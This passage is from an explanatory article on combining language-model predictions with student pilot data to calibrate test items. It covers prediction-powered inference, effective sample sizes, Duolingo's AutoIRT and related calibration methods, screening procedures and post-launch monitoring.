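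The large group has to consist of additional people. In an example from Hou and Wang, ρ is 0.6 and 100 people answer. With predictions for 900 others, the 100 count as about 148, compared with 156 if the large group were unlimited. Running the model again on the same 900 would not raise the figure of 148.

When the second group is large, the best weight for the predictions is the covariance between predictions and answers divided by the variance of the predictions. Suppose half the students answer correctly, ρ is 0.3 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4. The best weight is then 0.375, which reduces the variance of the estimate by 9% compared with using the pilot alone. A weight of 1 would increase it by 16%.

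### Why a good ranking of items is not enough

Most published correlations between models and students measure how well a model separates hard items from easy ones. Prediction-powered inference requires the model to predict which students will answer a given item correctly. If a model correctly predicts that 60% of students will solve one item and 30% another, but gives every student the same chance on a given item, its correlation across items could be perfect. The two averages in the formula would still always be equal, so the predictions would not improve on the estimate from the human pilot alone.

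Even perfect information about ability would not make ρ very high, because students' answers are partly unpredictable. If the Rasch model holds, abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, and predictions are based on every student's true ability and the item's exact difficulty, ρ would be only about 0.42 on an item that half of students solve, so 100 students would count as 121. Doubling the item's discrimination would raise ρ to about 0.63, and the 100 students would count as about 165. To reach 0.7 on an ordinary item, a model would need more information than a student's general level, for example that the student cannot borrow in subtraction.

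So far the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of 13%. Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14% in two social surveys with 100 human responses. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers with enough human data to correct the model would still need the model.

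Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried the method with a pilot of 74 people from a Korean survey on COVID-19 misinformation. They scored how well each person could tell true claims from false ones, and simulated and real people's scores correlated at only 0.12 to 0.37, depending on the prompting method. The correction helped most where the simulation was worst. Real people rated false claims 2.04 on average on a four-point scale. The correction moved one simulation's average from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the real average, but it made another less accurate, moving it from 2.02 to 2.11. After correction, all four prompting methods gave nearly the same value, which suggests the corrected figures mostly reflected the pilot's own average.

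The trial by Choi's team also shows why the model must not be trained on the pilot answers. A model that has memorised them makes no errors on the pilot group, so the formula has nothing to correct. One model trained on the pilot answers predicted an average of 1.57, which the formula corrected only to 1.58.

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, propose another estimator that learns from the data how much to rely on generated cases. In large samples, useless generated data does not make the estimates worse, but this guarantee does not extend to a pilot of 50 students.

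For most tests, if students' earlier scores are available, a developer should first try using a regression on those scores to correct for a pilot group that is too strong or too weak. This is simpler than using a language model, which is worth adding only if it predicts individual answers better than the regression does.

### How Duolingo calibrates items with few answers

The Duolingo English Test, an online test for university applicants and others, is the best-documented case of combining model predictions with test takers' answers. Most of the published work concerns two short vocabulary tasks, in which test takers either decide whether a string of letters is a real English word or complete a partly hidden word in a sentence.

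*AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Mulcaire and colleagues, 2024) predicts item properties from features such as word frequency, then updates these predictions with answers from the free practice test. The paper compares this method with a standard IRT model that uses no features. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates on new items in the word-completion task.

| Answers per new item | Standard IRT model | AutoIRT, with features |
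|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The 0.68 in the first row required no knowledge of the new items, because the test chooses items partly by ability, and so the ability of the people who received an item gives some information about their results. Without answers, the features added little. With 20 answers, AutoIRT did almost as well as the standard model with 80. Some of this gain came from better estimates of people's abilities, since an older method that also used features reached only 0.89 with 20 answers.

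Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, tested predictions on word-completion items held out completely from training. Fifteen simple measures, mostly of word frequency, predicted answers better on their own than when combined with numerical summaries of the text from BERT, a small language model. They attribute this to overfitting, because they had only 468 training items, and expect that a larger bank could change the result. Vocabulary items also suit simple measures because rare words tend to be hard, whereas a multi-step mathematics problem has no equally simple clue to its difficulty.

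Duolingo's current calibration program, which Nydick, Liao and Lockwood (2026) describe in *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE) for Explanatory IRT*, makes each prediction a prior:

item's difficulty = prediction from its features + the item's own deviation

The program uses the whole bank to estimate how large these deviations from the predictions usually are, so the width of the prior comes from the data, much as Zou and Liu recommend. The estimate for an item with five answers stays close to the prediction, while the estimate for an item with 500 depends almost entirely on the answers.

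In *S2A3* (2026), Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues put new items into the scored test without a separate pilot. The scoring averages over plausible values of each item's difficulty, which reduces the influence of items whose difficulty is uncertain. Under the Rasch model, if an item's difficulty is known to be 0, students at θ = −1 and θ = 1 differ by 46 percentage points in their chance of answering correctly. If the difficulty is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.9 logits, the gap used in scoring shrinks to about 41 points. The test also selects uncertain items more often if they might be informative, which gathers data on them faster.

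In 100,000 simulated sessions, this preference for uncertain items did not make scores noticeably less accurate. But the researchers drew the items' true properties from the calibration program's estimates, so they assumed that the program's uncertainty was correct and could not test what happens when the predictions are badly wrong.

The method gives little protection against a wrong answer key. In Sharpnack and Lo's formula, discrimination is always positive, but an item with the wrong key usually has negative discrimination. Such an item would look like one that separates people poorly, and a few candidates would lose marks before the system stopped choosing it. A testing body without Duolingo's volume of answers would take longer to notice the error. For most programmes, new items should therefore stay unscored until students' answers have confirmed the key.

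### A procedure for a smaller pilot

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* recommends using language models as cheap screeners, once the developer has corrected their overall bias, but not as final judges of difficulty. A procedure along these lines has five steps:

1. Run the model on all the drafts, and have editors check the ones it flags.
2. Pilot the surviving items on students, together with a random sample of the rejected ones.
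3. Combine predictions and answers, using a prior whose width comes from the pilot.
4. Place later batches of new items unscored in live tests.
5. Repeat the validation whenever the model, the prompt or the student population changes.

**Rejected items.** The random sample in step 2 lets the developer estimate how many sound drafts the model rejected. Suppose the developer pilots a random 20 of the 58 drafts that the model flagged in the earlier screening example. Each represents 2.9 rejected drafts, so if 12 are sound, the model probably rejected about 35 sound drafts, with a plausible range of 24 to 45. If editors find an obvious fault in one of the 20, they can count it as faulty without showing it to students, but replacing it with a better draft would mean the sample was no longer random.

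The sample also prevents bias in the estimate of the model's error. If the model rejects every item it rates as very hard, a pilot of the remaining items can't show whether those ratings were wrong.

Using the model's predicted difficulty as a prior rarely justifies a much smaller pilot on its own, since it usually replaces only a handful of students per item. The pilot also needs enough students to check discrimination, distractors and group differences, which the predicted difficulty does not help with. Most of the saving will come from piloting fewer faulty drafts and giving each item to students at a suitable level.

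**Unscored seeding** mixes new, unscored items into a scored test. Candidates who cannot tell which items count make the same effort on the new ones. If 2,000 candidates each receive 5 of 50 new items, they provide 200 answers per item. The developer should assign the new items at random, at least at first, so that facility and distractor results describe the whole population. The drawbacks are that candidates spend time on questions that do not help their score, and each item becomes known to more people.

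Predictions can help the developer decide which seeded items to examine first. With 50 answers per item and a model RMSE of 0.90, the gap between an item's predicted and measured difficulty should typically be about 0.94 logits. A gap of more than 1.9 logits is therefore unusual. Either the item has a fault or the prediction doesn't reflect something about how students approach it.

### Monitoring after the launch

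For every new item, the developer can divide the gap between the students' result and the prediction by its expected size:

z = (students' result − prediction) / √(model's RMSE² + pilot's standard error²)

Over many items, z should average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. An average of 0.5 over 50 items would be strong evidence that new items are harder than predicted. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the prior is too narrow. With the figures above, the model's true RMSE would be about 1.4 instead of 0.90, and each prediction would provide as much information as responses from 2 students instead of 5.

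After changing models, the developer should also get a new linking rule and RMSE from the new validation study, and should avoid mixing predictions from the two versions. Old items need rechecking too, because their difficulty can change even if the model stays the same. Sharpnack and colleagues list changes to the test's screen layout, test takers and preparation materials as reasons to recalibrate the whole bank. On the practice test, they first calibrated the word-completion task from a limited pilot, and the correlation between repeat test takers' two scores on that task was about 0.50. It was about 0.63 after they recalibrated the items with more recent answers.

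Regular recalibration can also produce overconfident estimates by counting the same prior several times. Suppose a prediction is worth 5 students' answers and an item receives 10 answers in each of four quarters. If the developer calibrates each quarter separately and combines the results, the item seems to have 4 × 15 = 60 answers, but counting the prediction only once gives 40 + 5 = 45. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) remove the repeated priors and put a single one back. On four quarters of Duolingo data, with tens of thousands of items in each, their difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998 with those from one analysis of all the data, and the estimates' uncertainties also agreed closely.

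For some items, the answers add so little information that the subtraction leaves no usable estimate, so the method uses the feature-based prediction instead. Jewsbury and colleagues use the share of these items to judge whether each quarter contains enough data. A smaller testing body can keep a similar count of live-test items whose difficulty estimates still come mainly from a model's prediction.
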